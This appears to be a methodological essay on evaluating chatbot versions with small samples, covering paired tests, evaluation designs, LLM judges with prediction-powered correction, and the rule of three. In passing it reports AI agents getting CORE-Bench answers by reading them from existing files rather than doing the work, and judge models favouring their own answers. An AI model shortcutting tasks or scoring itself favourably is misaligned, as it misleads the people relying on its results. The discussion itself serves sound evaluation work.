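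*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each version of the test gives a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0%, and 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The paper advises against reporting the exact test in any situation. Because the two tests give p-values on different sides of 0.05 here, the team must choose one before it sees the data.

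The p-value doesn't show how large the gain may be. For that, Arawjo recommends an interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012. It adds one question to each of the two groups on which the versions disagreed. If b questions favoured the new version, c favoured the old one and N is the total:

p₁ = (b + 1) / (N + 2)

p₂ = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

interval = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (N + 2) )

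With b = 11, c = 3 and N = 40, p₁ is 0.286 and p₂ is 0.095. The interval is 0.190 ± 0.178, a rise of 1 to 37 percentage points in the share of good responses.

In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no scores, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 98% of the time on average and 92% in the worst scenario. The bootstrap interval contained it 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% with 100. The May–Johnson interval is narrower and did well on average, but Arawjo rejected it because it fell to 80% in one scenario.

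If the team had ignored the pairing and compared 14 of 40 with 22 of 40 as if they came from different questions, the p-value would have been 0.07. Pairing helped only moderately because the two versions' yes-or-no scores have a correlation of 0.35. Reducing each rating to yes or no, meaning good or not good, loses some of the similarity between the versions' ratings.

The team should also want more than 40 questions. If the true rise is 20 points and the versions disagree on 35% of questions, 40 questions give about 58% power, and reaching 80% takes about 67 questions. Two unpaired rounds would need 96 ratings each for the same power. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p test needed about 104 pairs on average to detect a difference of 15 points, 43 for 25 points and 24 for 35 points. They warn against planning a study with these averages, since the number of pairs needed depends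 heavily on how often the two versions disagree.

### The same forty questions with full ratings

The mean rating rose from 2.95 to 3.425, a gain of 0.475. The new version scored higher on 19 questions, lower on 8 and the same on 13.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes into account how large these changes are as well as their direction:

1. Subtract the old rating from the new one for each question and drop the 13 questions with no change, which leaves 27.
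2. Rank the 27 changes by size, ignoring their direction. Changes of equal size share the average of their ranks, so the 19 changes of one point each get rank 10, the six changes of two points get 22.5, and the two changes of three points get 26.5.
3. Add up the ranks of the increases: 12 × 10 + 5 × 22.5 + 2 × 26.5 = 285.5. The decreases add up to 92.5.
4. Compare these sums with what equally good versions would produce. Each sum would then be 189 on average, with a standard deviation of 39.8 (half the square root of the sum of the squared ranks).

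The observed sum is (285.5 − 189) / 39.8 = 2.42 standard deviations above the average, which gives a p-value of 0.015.

Wilcoxon's test partly assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, because it ranks the changes and so treats a rise from 1 to 3 as equal to a rise from 3 to 5. A sign test avoids this assumption by counting only the 19 increases and 8 decreases, and it gives a mid-p value of 0.036.

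To estimate the size of the gain, the team can treat the 40 differences as a single sample. They have a standard deviation of 1.15 and a standard error of 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.84. An unpaired analysis of the same ratings gives a standard error of 0.26, an interval from −0.04 to 0.99 and a p-value of 0.07. The two versions' ratings correlate at 0.50 in this example.

In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, Wilcoxon's test and the paired t test performed similarly. When the two versions were equally good, Wilcoxon gave false alarms 4.1% of the time and the t test 4.7%. Power was 47% for Wilcoxon and 49% for the t test. Arawjo prefers Wilcoxon because it is slightly more cautious in very small samples. The t interval's coverage of the difference averaged 94.7% but fell to 74% in the worst scenario. Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval instead, whose coverage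 never fell below 87%.

All these calculations treat the 40 differences as independent, although only eight people supplied them. Pairing removes the effect of a rater's general strictness, but not of a rater's preference for the new version. If three of the eight prefer long answers and the new version writes longer ones, their 15 differences will be similar. As with any clustered ratings, the team should also check whether the eight people's average differences support the same conclusion.

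### What AgriHubi's log would have allowed

AgriHubi's database stored every question and response, so the team could have run the August version on April's questions and compared the results with April's responses, without restarting the April version.

If the team had used the two rounds' 114 ratings to compare both versions on 57 of April's questions, the minimum detectable difference would have been about 0.48, assuming a standard deviation of 1.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between paired ratings. With two separate rounds it was 0.70, even if all the ratings were independent.

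For a fair comparison, the August raters would have had to rate April's responses again, without knowing which were old. Reusing the April ratings would have reintroduced differences in who the raters were, how strict they were and what they expected. Blind re-rating also measures how much raters' standards have changed. If April's responses had a mean of 2.6 in April and 2.3 when rated blind in August, raters had become stricter by about 0.3, and a plain comparison of the two rounds would understate the improvement by that much.

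April's questions would still have favoured the August version somewhat, because developers had changed the document search in response to April's complaints. A sounder test would run both versions on both rounds' questions. Suppose the old version scored 2.6 on April's questions and 2.8 on August's, and the new version scored 2.8 and 3.0. The original study would have compared 2.6 with 3.0 and found a gain of 0.4, of which half came from the new version and half from easier questions.

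### Anchor questions, live tests and side-by-side choices

Replaying saved questions is one of several fair ways to compare versions. The table shows the standard error of the difference for five designs with 47 ratings of each version. These figures are based on the split of variance given above, a standard deviation of 1.3, and ten raters for each version, on the assumption that no rater particularly favors one version.

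| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Two rounds with different people and different questions | 0.39 |
| Live test, each person gets one version at random | 0.39 |
| Same questions, different people for each version | 0.37 |
| Live test, each question goes to a version at random | 0.22 |
| Same questions, same person rates both versions | 0.19 |

Under these assumptions, using the same raters improves precision far more than using the same questions. The standard error does not measure bias, though. Two separate rounds are as precise as a live test that assigns each person to one version, but only the rounds can be biased by differences between the April and August users or in what they asked.

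**Anchor questions** are a small fixed set that the team includes in every round, alongside whatever users choose to ask. They let a team follow a long series of versions, which replaying old and new side by side does not do well. They are a weak test of any single change, because with 15 anchor questions, each rated once per round by a different person, the minimum detectable difference is about 1.2 points. More raters per question would help, but there would still be only 15 questions. Anchor questions are best used to detect serious breakage and to supply old responses for blind re-rating. If AgriHubi's developers had run such a set at each of their eight iterations, they would have had the consistent series that Hasan and colleagues say they lacked.

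In a live test, the system assigns each incoming question or user to a version at random. The two groups may still differ in how hard their questions are or how strictly users rate, but only by chance, which the standard error allows for. A live test covers everything a user experiences, including speed and follow-up questions. The assignment should happen after the user has typed the question, so that nobody can hold back questions from a version they dislike. Assigning each question separately is much more precise than assigning each person, but switching versions in the middle of a conversation would confuse people, so assigning whole conversations is a good compromise.

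In a side-by-side comparison, raters see both responses and choose the better one. People can often see a difference between two texts that they would each rate 3, and their choice depends less on how strict they are that day. In the invented data, 13 of 40 questions ended in a tie, and a direct choice could have recovered some information from them. The team can analyse the choices with the same coin-toss calculation as in McNemar's test. But the choices don't measure how good either version is, so a version that wins 70% of them may still be too poor to release. A practical approach is to have raters score each response and then choose between them if the scores are equal.

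### Five evaluators and twenty papers

The CORE-Bench experiment by Nadgir and colleagues shows what a very small study can do with a careful design. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results by running the original code. Since the best agents now solve nearly all of its tasks, the researchers asked how much an agent helps a person do the same kind of work, and they measured working time rather than ratings.

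Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, ten in machine learning and ten in social science. Each evaluator attempted ten papers. For five they worked with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, and for the other five they could use ordinary web searches but no generative AI. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, at least one with Codex and at least one without. The assignment of papers and conditions was otherwise random, and each evaluator worked through the papers in a random order. Each of the 50 sessions lasted at most three hours.

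A person who has reproduced a paper once can't do it again as if it were new, so strict pairing was impossible. Nadgir and colleagues balanced the design across both papers and people instead, and analysed it with this model:

log(duration) = constant + effect of condition + effect of paper + effect of evaluator + remaining variation

The paper and evaluator effects keep a hard paper or a slow worker from counting for or against the agent. Because the model uses the logarithm of session length, its estimate can be converted to a ratio. The estimate for working without the agent was 0.7485 (standard error 0.0919), and e to the power of 0.7485 is 2.11, so sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). The 95% interval for this ratio is roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

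The study found an effect mainly because the effect was very large. If the sessions are treated as independent, the standard error implies that durations still varied by about 0.33 on the logarithmic scale after allowing for papers and evaluators, and the agent's effect was more than twice that. For a chatbot whose ratings vary as in the worked case above, a gain of 0.3 points would be about a third of the variation that remains after pairing, and the same 50 sessions would rarely detect an effect of that relative size. The balanced design also helped, because papers differ greatly in how long they take, and those differences would have added noise to a simple comparison of two groups.

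The study's weaknesses are serious, but they affect the exact figure more than the direction of the result. All five evaluators had co-written the paper. They knew when they had the agent and may have worked more slowly without it. The researchers didn't give evaluators papers they had seen during selection, and they published the session logs, but the evaluators' expectations could still have affected the results. Evaluators reported that, once started, the agent finished 19 of 25 sessions without their help. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with it did. Working slightly more slowly could not easily produce such a gap, and the time limit probably made the measured ratio too small.

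Five people are also very few clusters, so the researchers used a small-sample correction called CR2, which left the test with only 3.7 degrees of freedom. The result was still significant. But even with the correction, five data scientists are not representative of researchers in general. The study also did not establish whether the agent's results were more often correct, because there were no verified answers to check them against.

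### Do saved questions stay useful?

The most serious objection to reusing a question set is that developers tune their system to it. They read the failures and adjust the prompt until those questions work, which raises the score but leaves the system much the same. Nadgir and colleagues describe developers doing this with benchmarks, adapting prompts, tools and time limits to the failures they see. They also found that 20 of the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks let an agent get the answer without doing the work, for example by reading it from an existing file.

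To see whether high scores carried over, they tested 12 configurations of Codex CLI on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Average accuracy was about 91%, compared with 94% on the corrected original set, so these agents had not merely adapted to the old tasks. This is only limited reassurance for a chatbot team, which tunes one system directly against its own few dozen questions. Hu and Tang's experiments with small tests, described earlier, show how much such tuning can inflate scores.

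A team can protect itself by using each saved question in only one final comparison. The developers don't see the question before then. Afterwards they may study it and tune on it, and a new question from the log replaces it. This is easy while people are using the system, because new questions arrive every week. The rule can't apply to anchor questions, which is another reason not to base a claim of improvement on them alone.

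Saved questions also go out of date, because what users ask changes with the season and the right answer to a question about a subsidy changes with the rules. A log can also favour the version that produced it. If bilingual users have given up on Swedish, the log will contain hardly any Swedish questions, and the comparison won't show that a new version has become good at Swedish. Drawing questions from the most recent weeks solves the first problem. To solve the second, the team has to add questions from former users or on topics that have disappeared from the log, and report the results on those questions separately.

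Conversations are harder to replay, because what a user writes next depends on the previous response. The team can replay just the opening questions, which avoids this problem but penalises a version that begins by asking the farmer what kind of soil he has. It can also give both versions the old conversation up to some point and compare their next responses, but then the new version has to continue from answers it would not have given. Neither method shows whether a conversation would have ended well. If most users in the log ask one question and leave, the team loses little by replaying openings. If most conversations run to several turns, it needs a live test with random assignment, even though that takes more ratings.

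## Adding an LLM judge to a few human ratings

Running 500 saved questions through two versions of a system produces 1,000 responses. The eight raters in the paired design would get through about 80 of them. An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question, a response and scoring instructions and returns a rating. It can rate all 1,000 responses within hours and at low cost. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about 0.1 cents per comparison of two responses for the best setup and 1.5 cents for the runner-up. It is safer to use the judge's scores to supplement a small number of human ratings than to replace the raters with the judge.

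### Why judge scores alone mislead

Suppose users like two versions equally, but the new one writes longer answers, and the judge scores longer answers 0.3 points higher than users would. The judge rates 5,000 responses from each version, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the difference is 0.024, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.25 to 0.35, although the true gain is zero. A larger sample makes this wrong conclusion more likely, as it does when the question mix shifts. With only 50 scores per version, the interval would usually have included zero.

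A judge with this preference would have favoured AgriHubi's August version, with its higher length limit, whether or not farmers did.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and 12 judge models chose between pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%. On overall quality, the judges hardly differed from people when the two answers had similar lengths, but when one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

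Length bias depends on the judge, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a standard penalty. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter. Formatting mattered more than length. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges chose the one with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared the same 30 pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time.

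Newer models have biases too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Showing the judges the models' names made the effect slightly smaller. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show whose rankings are right. But if a team switches its assistant to the same model it uses as its judge, the score may well rise for that reason alone.

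Averaging several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, a majority vote of the five best judges matched human choices no better than the best single judge. When one of the five disagreed with the human choice, another of them also disagreed 69% of the time. Some of these disagreements may come from the human labels, since only one person labelled each pair.

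### High agreement is not enough

Researchers often justify using judge scores by having people rate a few dozen of the same responses and reporting how well those ratings agree with the judge's. They then run significance tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges of varying bias and accuracy. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most frequent when weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.90. Weighted kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The false positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement lowered the risk, but about 37% of tests still gave false positives at a kappa of 0.81.

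An LLM judge that agrees more with human raters may be more likely to produce a false difference between two versions of a system. A plausible reason is that low agreement can come from large random errors in the judge's ratings, which also make any difference harder to detect. As these errors shrink, agreement rises, but a small bias towards one version becomes easier to detect and shows up in the test as a difference between the versions.

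Arawjo also produced a false finding from real data, using 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters' average scores for the four topics were between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.47). Arawjo then averaged the scores of six judge models from six providers, all given examples rated by experts. On a random 30 essays per topic, the judges' scores agreed with the raters' at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally considered substantial. Yet a test on the judges' scores for all 860 essays found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points lower.

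After Arawjo corrected the judge scores with the human ratings, p was 0.31. The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of 300 repetitions, each with different essays in the human-rated sample. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were so close, so the example shows that judge scores can mislead researchers despite random sampling, several judges and respectable agreement, but not how often this happens.

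A biased judge can also hide an improvement. In a simulated example by Arawjo, a plainer writing style is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge scores longer responses higher and estimates the difference at −0.08. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human ratings per version gives a gain of 1.43, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The correction reversed the judge's verdict in only about 63% of repeated samples, so 15 ratings were often too few.

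### Correcting the judge step by step

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method works with any cheap prediction of an expensive measurement. For a user study it has four steps:

1. The judge rates all N responses.
2. People rate n of them, chosen at random.
3. The team subtracts the judge's mean from the people's mean on those n responses. This is the average error of the judge, with the sign reversed.
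4. It adds the result to the judge's mean for all N responses.

corrected mean = judge's mean on all N + (people's mean on the n − judge's mean on the n)

Suppose the judge rates 500 responses and gives them a mean of 3.60. People rate 50 of these and give them a mean of 2.90, while the judge's mean for the same 50 is 3.50. The judge's mean is 0.60 higher than the human mean on those 50, so the corrected mean for all 500 is 3.60 − 0.60 = 3.00.

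The same calculation can start from the human ratings: 2.90 + (3.60 − 3.50) = 3.00. By the judge's scores, the 50 responses were slightly worse than the 500 as a whole, so we add 0.10 to the human mean. If the judge scored every response one point higher, both of its means would rise by one and the result would still be 3.00.

If the judge's scores barely follow human opinion, adding them contributes more noise than information. The original paper gives an example of this from an analysis of deforestation. When the researchers replaced their prediction model with a cruder one, the corrected method needed 40 human-labelled data points to reach a significant result, and human labels alone needed 35. A later version therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight:

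corrected mean = people's mean on the n + weight × (judge's mean on all N − judge's mean on the n)

The best weight is r × (standard deviation of the human ratings / standard deviation of the judge's scores), where r is the correlation between the two. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. If both standard deviations are 1.2 and r is 0.63, the weight is 0.63 and the corrected mean in the example is 2.96. Its standard error is 0.136, compared with 0.170 for the 50 human ratings alone.

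To compare two versions on the same questions, the team applies the method to the differences between their scores. For example, the judge's ratings might show a gain of 0.50 over 500 questions. On the 40 questions that people also rated, the judge's ratings show a gain of 0.45 and the human ratings show 0.20. With a weight of 1, the corrected gain is 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.45) = 0.25. Here r is the correlation between the judge's differences and the human differences. A judge that only recognises which questions are hard may correlate well with human ratings of each version, but it will be of little use for this comparison because question difficulty largely cancels out of the differences.

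### How many human ratings the judge is worth

With the best weight, the corrected mean is as precise as it would be if the team had multiplied its human ratings by:

gain = 1 / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

For r² = 0.4, n = 50 and N = 500, this is 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.56, so the 50 ratings count as 78. The table gives the result for other values, always with 50 human ratings:

| r² | 100 responses in total | 500 | 5,000 |
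|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56 | 61 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 78 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 71 | 109 | 123 |
| 0.8 | 83 | 179 | 240 |

Going from 500 to 5,000 responses adds little unless the judge is very good. Arawjo recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a weighted kappa of about 0.6, and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

A judge may not be able to reach an r² of 0.4 with ratings by ordinary users, because it gets the question and the response but no information about the rater. In the variance split used earlier, questions and their responses account for only 20% of the variation in ratings, so even a judge that predicted this part perfectly would have an r² of 0.2 with single ratings. Averaging three people's ratings for each response would raise the limit to 0.43, but the same 50 ratings would then cover only a third as many responses, which cancels the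 benefit. Trained raters who follow shared criteria probably differ less. In Arawjo's essay example, where the human score was the average of two such raters, r² was 0.42.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan how many human ratings to buy. If a study without a judge would need T human ratings, a study with one needs:

human ratings = T × (1 − r²) / (1 − r² × T/N)

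With T = 200, r² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge scores, 65 human ratings are enough. With only 400 judge scores, the study needs 93. However many responses the judge rates, the study still needs at least T × (1 − r²) human ratings, which is 60 here.

AgriHubi would have needed 290 human ratings per round to detect a gain of 0.3. With 2,000 judge scores per round and an r² of 0.4 between judge scores and human ratings, it would have needed about 185. For 50 human ratings per round to be enough, r² would have to be about 0.85.

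Kim warns that a small pilot can overestimate r², which leaves the team with too few human ratings. An r² of 0.4 measured on 30 responses has a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.65. With T = 200 and 2,000 judge scores, the team could need anywhere from 75 to 180 human ratings across that interval. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low r².

### Too few human ratings

The team has to estimate the best weight from the same few human ratings that it is trying to supplement. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested this approach on more than 50,000 chatbot answers that people had marked as refusals or not. For each sample size, they ran 350 trials, each time drawing a small set of human labels and 1,000 machine labels. The weighted method had a smaller error than human labels alone over the whole collection, but its error was about 20% larger for some individual chatbots.

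Eyre and Madras trace the problem to judges whose scores hardly vary. The formula for the weight divides by the variance of the judge's scores, so when that variance is small, a slight error in the rest of the formula produces a large error in the weight. They use ridge regression, which adds a constant to the divisor and so pulls the weight towards zero. This made the error in the bad cases about 10% smaller than with human labels alone.

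*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out when the weighted method helps. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and the number of judge scores is unlimited, r has to exceed 1/√(n − 2). That is 0.28 for 15 human ratings and 0.14 for 50, which most usable judges would reach. The confidence intervals are a bigger problem. On a set of protein data with an r of 0.81, the usual 95% intervals from 20 human labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, because the formula treats the weight as known. The intervals were accurate when Mani and colleagues split the labels in two and used each half to set the weight for the other.

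Arawjo's software adjusts the weight for small samples and applies its minimum of 15 to the human ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 ratings for each version, so comparing two versions takes at least 60, almost as many as AgriHubi collected in April.

If the ratings are only "good" or "bad", the team can instead estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If it flags 24% of all responses, the share b that is actually bad satisfies 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.24, so b is 20%. The 80% is uncertain when there are few human ratings. If it comes from 8 of 10 bad responses, the judge's true rate could easily be 65% or 85%.

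*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of bad responses and both of the judge's error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range based on the human ratings. In the example of 8 out of 10, the range would be about 60% to 88%. These limits introduce some bias but reduce random error. In the paper's tests, the mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, a modest gain for the extra work.

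### Random selection and an untouched sample

The correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same on rated and unrated responses. This holds if the team picks the responses for rating at random, but it often fails if users choose which responses to rate. Suppose the judge scores responses with a factual error one point too high and all others correctly. If one response in ten has a factual error, the correction should be −0.1. If annoyed users rate mostly bad responses, so that half of the rated ones have a factual error, the correction becomes −0.5 and the final score is 0.4 too low.

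To use a judge, the AgriHubi team would have to draw responses at random from its log for both versions and have people rate those responses. It would need ratings for both because the judge's error can differ between versions, for example if it overrates long answers. Kim suggests collecting more human ratings for the types of question on which the judge is least reliable, which is valid if the team chooses responses at random within each type and weights the types correctly. The saving was at most 13% when r² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

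The correction also requires a judge that was not tuned on the rated responses. If developers adjust the judge's instructions until its disagreements with the human ratings disappear, the judge will make smaller errors on those responses than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as a violation. Before anyone looks at the ratings, a team with 50 of them could set aside 20 at random for tuning and use the other 30 for the correction.

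The method corrects the judge towards the human ratings, so if farmers give high ratings to confident but wrong answers, the corrected score will also be too high.

### What a judge cannot supply

The judge adds information about more responses but doesn't add users. If ten users gave the 50 ratings, those ten may be stricter or more lenient than users in general, however many responses the judge scores, so the interval still has to allow for clustering by user.

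Having a model play the users doesn't help either if it is told only which version of the system each user tried. Arawjo points out that it will then predict the same rating for everyone who used the same version. Predictions that don't vary within a group can't correlate with the differences between the people in it, so the correction returns the human average. Broska and colleagues, whom Arawjo cites, have shown that simulated participants could add information if each is based on a real participant's profile, but nobody has yet validated Arawjo's tests for this use.

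Similarly, a language model can write thousands of farming questions and the judge can rate the responses, but the average rating then describes responses to the kinds of questions a model would ask. Real users misspell names, leave out the soil type and ask about a subsidy that changed last week. The 450 unrated responses in the worked example are useful because they answer questions from the same log as the 50 rated ones.

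### Borrowing from earlier rounds

A team can also make a few new ratings go further by combining them with its older ones. In a Bayesian analysis, the older ratings can supply the prior distribution. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation a, and the new round has mean x and standard error b, the combined estimate (for roughly normal distributions) is:

combined mean = (m/a² + x/b²) / (1/a² + 1/b²)

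The more precise source gets more weight. April's mean rating was 2.63 (standard error 0.14) and August's was 2.94 (standard error 0.20). Using April's result as the prior for August gives a combined mean of 2.73 with a standard error of 0.12. This estimate is much more precise than August's alone, but it removes about two-thirds of August's gain over April, because using this prior means assuming that the two versions are equally good.

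The prior should allow for real change between versions. If the team expects successive versions to differ by about 0.3 points, it adds 0.3² to the prior's variance. The combined mean is then 2.85 with a standard error of 0.17, only a little more precise than August's ratings alone. Two rounds are far too few to estimate the 0.3, so the team has to choose it by judgement, and the combined estimate depends heavily on that choice.

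Ratings from earlier rounds can also mislead. If April's users asked harder questions or rated more strictly, the prior carries those differences into August's score. The combined score also can't properly measure improvement since April, because it already includes April's ratings. Unlike a judge's bias, a prior's influence shrinks as new ratings come in. With 470 ratings in August instead of 47, the prior that allows for change would lower the mean by only about 0.01.

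Any significant gain from a small study needs a plausibility check, and earlier rounds can also provide one. If no past change has moved the score by more than 0.3, a gain of 0.8 from 50 new ratings is probably mostly luck. The team should still publish the new round's ratings separately, alongside any combined estimate, so that readers with a different prior can use them.

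## What a few dozen responses can establish

A few dozen ratings are rarely enough to tell whether one version of an assistant is slightly better than another, even when the team asks both versions the same questions or adds an LLM judge. Other conclusions need far less data, and several of them are more useful early in a project than a precise average.

### That a fault exists

If an assistant cites a document that does not exist, that one response proves that the assistant can fabricate sources. This conclusion needs no confidence interval because it is about whether the fault can happen, not how often. It doesn't need a representative sample either, since a fault found by a developer's colleague is as real as one found by a farmer. Hasan and colleagues, for example, report that the passages AgriHubi retrieved sometimes included verbatim text from internal documents. A team has to deal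 with such a leak whatever the average rating is.

The chance of seeing a fault depends on how common it is. If it affects a share p of answers, one answer is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of answers with the fault | 10 answers | 30 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
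|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |

A sample of thirty responses will almost certainly include at least one example of a fault that affects one response in ten, but probably no examples of a fault that affects one in a hundred.

In practice the chances are lower than in the table, for two reasons. First, the formula treats the answers as independent, but a fault in one badly scanned document shows up only if somebody asks about that document. Ten questions about potatoes from the same person do little to expose bad advice on dairy cows. Second, somebody has to recognise the fault, which the evaluators in Aveiro failed to do with dozens of missing sources. If raters notice only half of the answers with a certain fault, a fault in 10% of answers is as hard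 to find as one in 5% that they always notice, and the chance of catching it in 30 answers drops from 96% to 79%. A team that worries about fabricated sources should therefore look up every source in the 30 answers itself rather than wait for a low rating.

### Are five users enough?

Designers of ordinary software have argued about a similar formula for decades. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies in which people had tested or inspected an interface. They found that the number of problems discovered by i people followed a simple curve:

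problems found = N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

Across the studies, one person had on average a 31% chance of revealing an average problem in the interface, so five people would find 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of the problems. A sixth person would mostly run into problems the first five had already revealed.

*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) turned this into a slogan that spread much further than the reasoning behind it. Nielsen accepted that finding every problem would take at least 15 users. He advised teams that could afford 15 to run three tests with five users each and fix the design after each one, because a second test finds most of the problems the first one missed and shows whether the fixes worked.

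Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

These results are compatible. Nielsen considered the average yield of a test in a series, where the next test makes up for an unlucky one. Faulkner measured how badly a single test can go, which matters more to a team that will test only once.

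The 31% average is less reliable than the slogan suggests. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, λ ranged from 0.12 for a suite of office programs to 0.58 for one group of expert evaluators. At 0.12, five users would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tested the office suite and found 145 problems, but 76 of those were found by only one person, so more probably remained. Some problems within a product are also easier to find than others. Suppose that half of them have a 55% chance of appearing with each user and the other half a 7% chance. The average is still 31%, but five users would find 98% of the first half and 30% of the second. That is 64% overall, compared with 84% if every problem had a 31% chance.

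Both sides of the dispute counted the problems users ran into. Neither claimed that testing five users is enough to measure how good a product is, and Nielsen's page refers to separate advice to test 20 users for usability metrics.

The chance of finding a fault in a chatbot depends mostly on the number and variety of responses, not the number of users. Everyone who tests an office program sees the same menus, but each chatbot user gets new responses to new questions. If a fault affects 10% of responses, five users have a 41% chance of exposing it by asking one question each, and up to a 96% chance by asking six different questions each. The users still matter because they decide what to ask. Nielsen recommends at least three people from each group when a product has three or more distinct groups of users. For AgriHubi, that could mean three farmers, three advisers and three researchers.

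### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a team checks 30 answers and finds no fabricated source. The true rate could still be above zero. The largest rate that fits the result reasonably well is the one at which 30 clean answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time. That rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The result is the rule of three:

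upper 95% limit after n answers without a failure ≈ 3/n

For 30 answers the limit is 10%, or 9.5% without the approximation. (The Wilson interval given earlier for 30 good responses out of 30 allows up to 11% bad ones, because it is built to leave 2.5% outside at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who had done 30 operations without a complication could not exclude a complication rate of one in ten, which patients would consider very high.

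A team needs about 300 answers with no failures (299 by the exact formula) to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. If one answer fails, the team needs 473 answers in total to reach 1%.

The rule has the same weaknesses as the formula for finding faults. If checkers miss half of the failures, 30 apparently clean answers rule out only failure rates above about 20%. The limit also applies to the whole mix of questions, not to each subject within it. If 2% of questions concern pesticide doses, a random sample of 300 answers contains about six on that subject, and six correct doses are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. A team that cares about pesticides has to check a few hundred pesticide answers, and that sample won't measure the error rate on other subjects.

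The same arithmetic can be used to check whether a repair worked. If a fault affected half of all Swedish answers and the repair did nothing, there would be only a 3% chance that five new answers were all clean, so five clean answers are good evidence that the fault has become rarer. For similarly strong evidence, the team needs 14 clean answers if the fault affected 20% of answers, and 29 if it affected 10%. The test questions must be new but of the same kind, since the developers may have repaired only the examples they saw.

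### Large differences and clear failures

A small sample is also enough when the difference between two versions is very large. About 25 ratings per round can be enough to detect a rise in good responses from 40% to 80%, and five people were enough to detect a halving of working time in the CORE-Bench experiment. If ten independent people each compare two responses and all ten prefer the one from the new version, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

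Such a result applies to the question people were asked. In Shaib and colleagues' comparison of news summaries, people strongly preferred GPT-4 to the small model StableLM when they ranked the summaries by general preference. When the question was which summary best captured the main details of the event, StableLM won a clear majority of comparisons. Both differences were large enough for a small study to find.

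A small study can also show that a version falls clearly short of a required standard. This takes only one round, so changes in raters or questions between rounds don't matter. The team has to set the standard before it sees the ratings. McKinney and colleagues suggest this for medical systems, with evaluations that pass or fail against a predetermined threshold.

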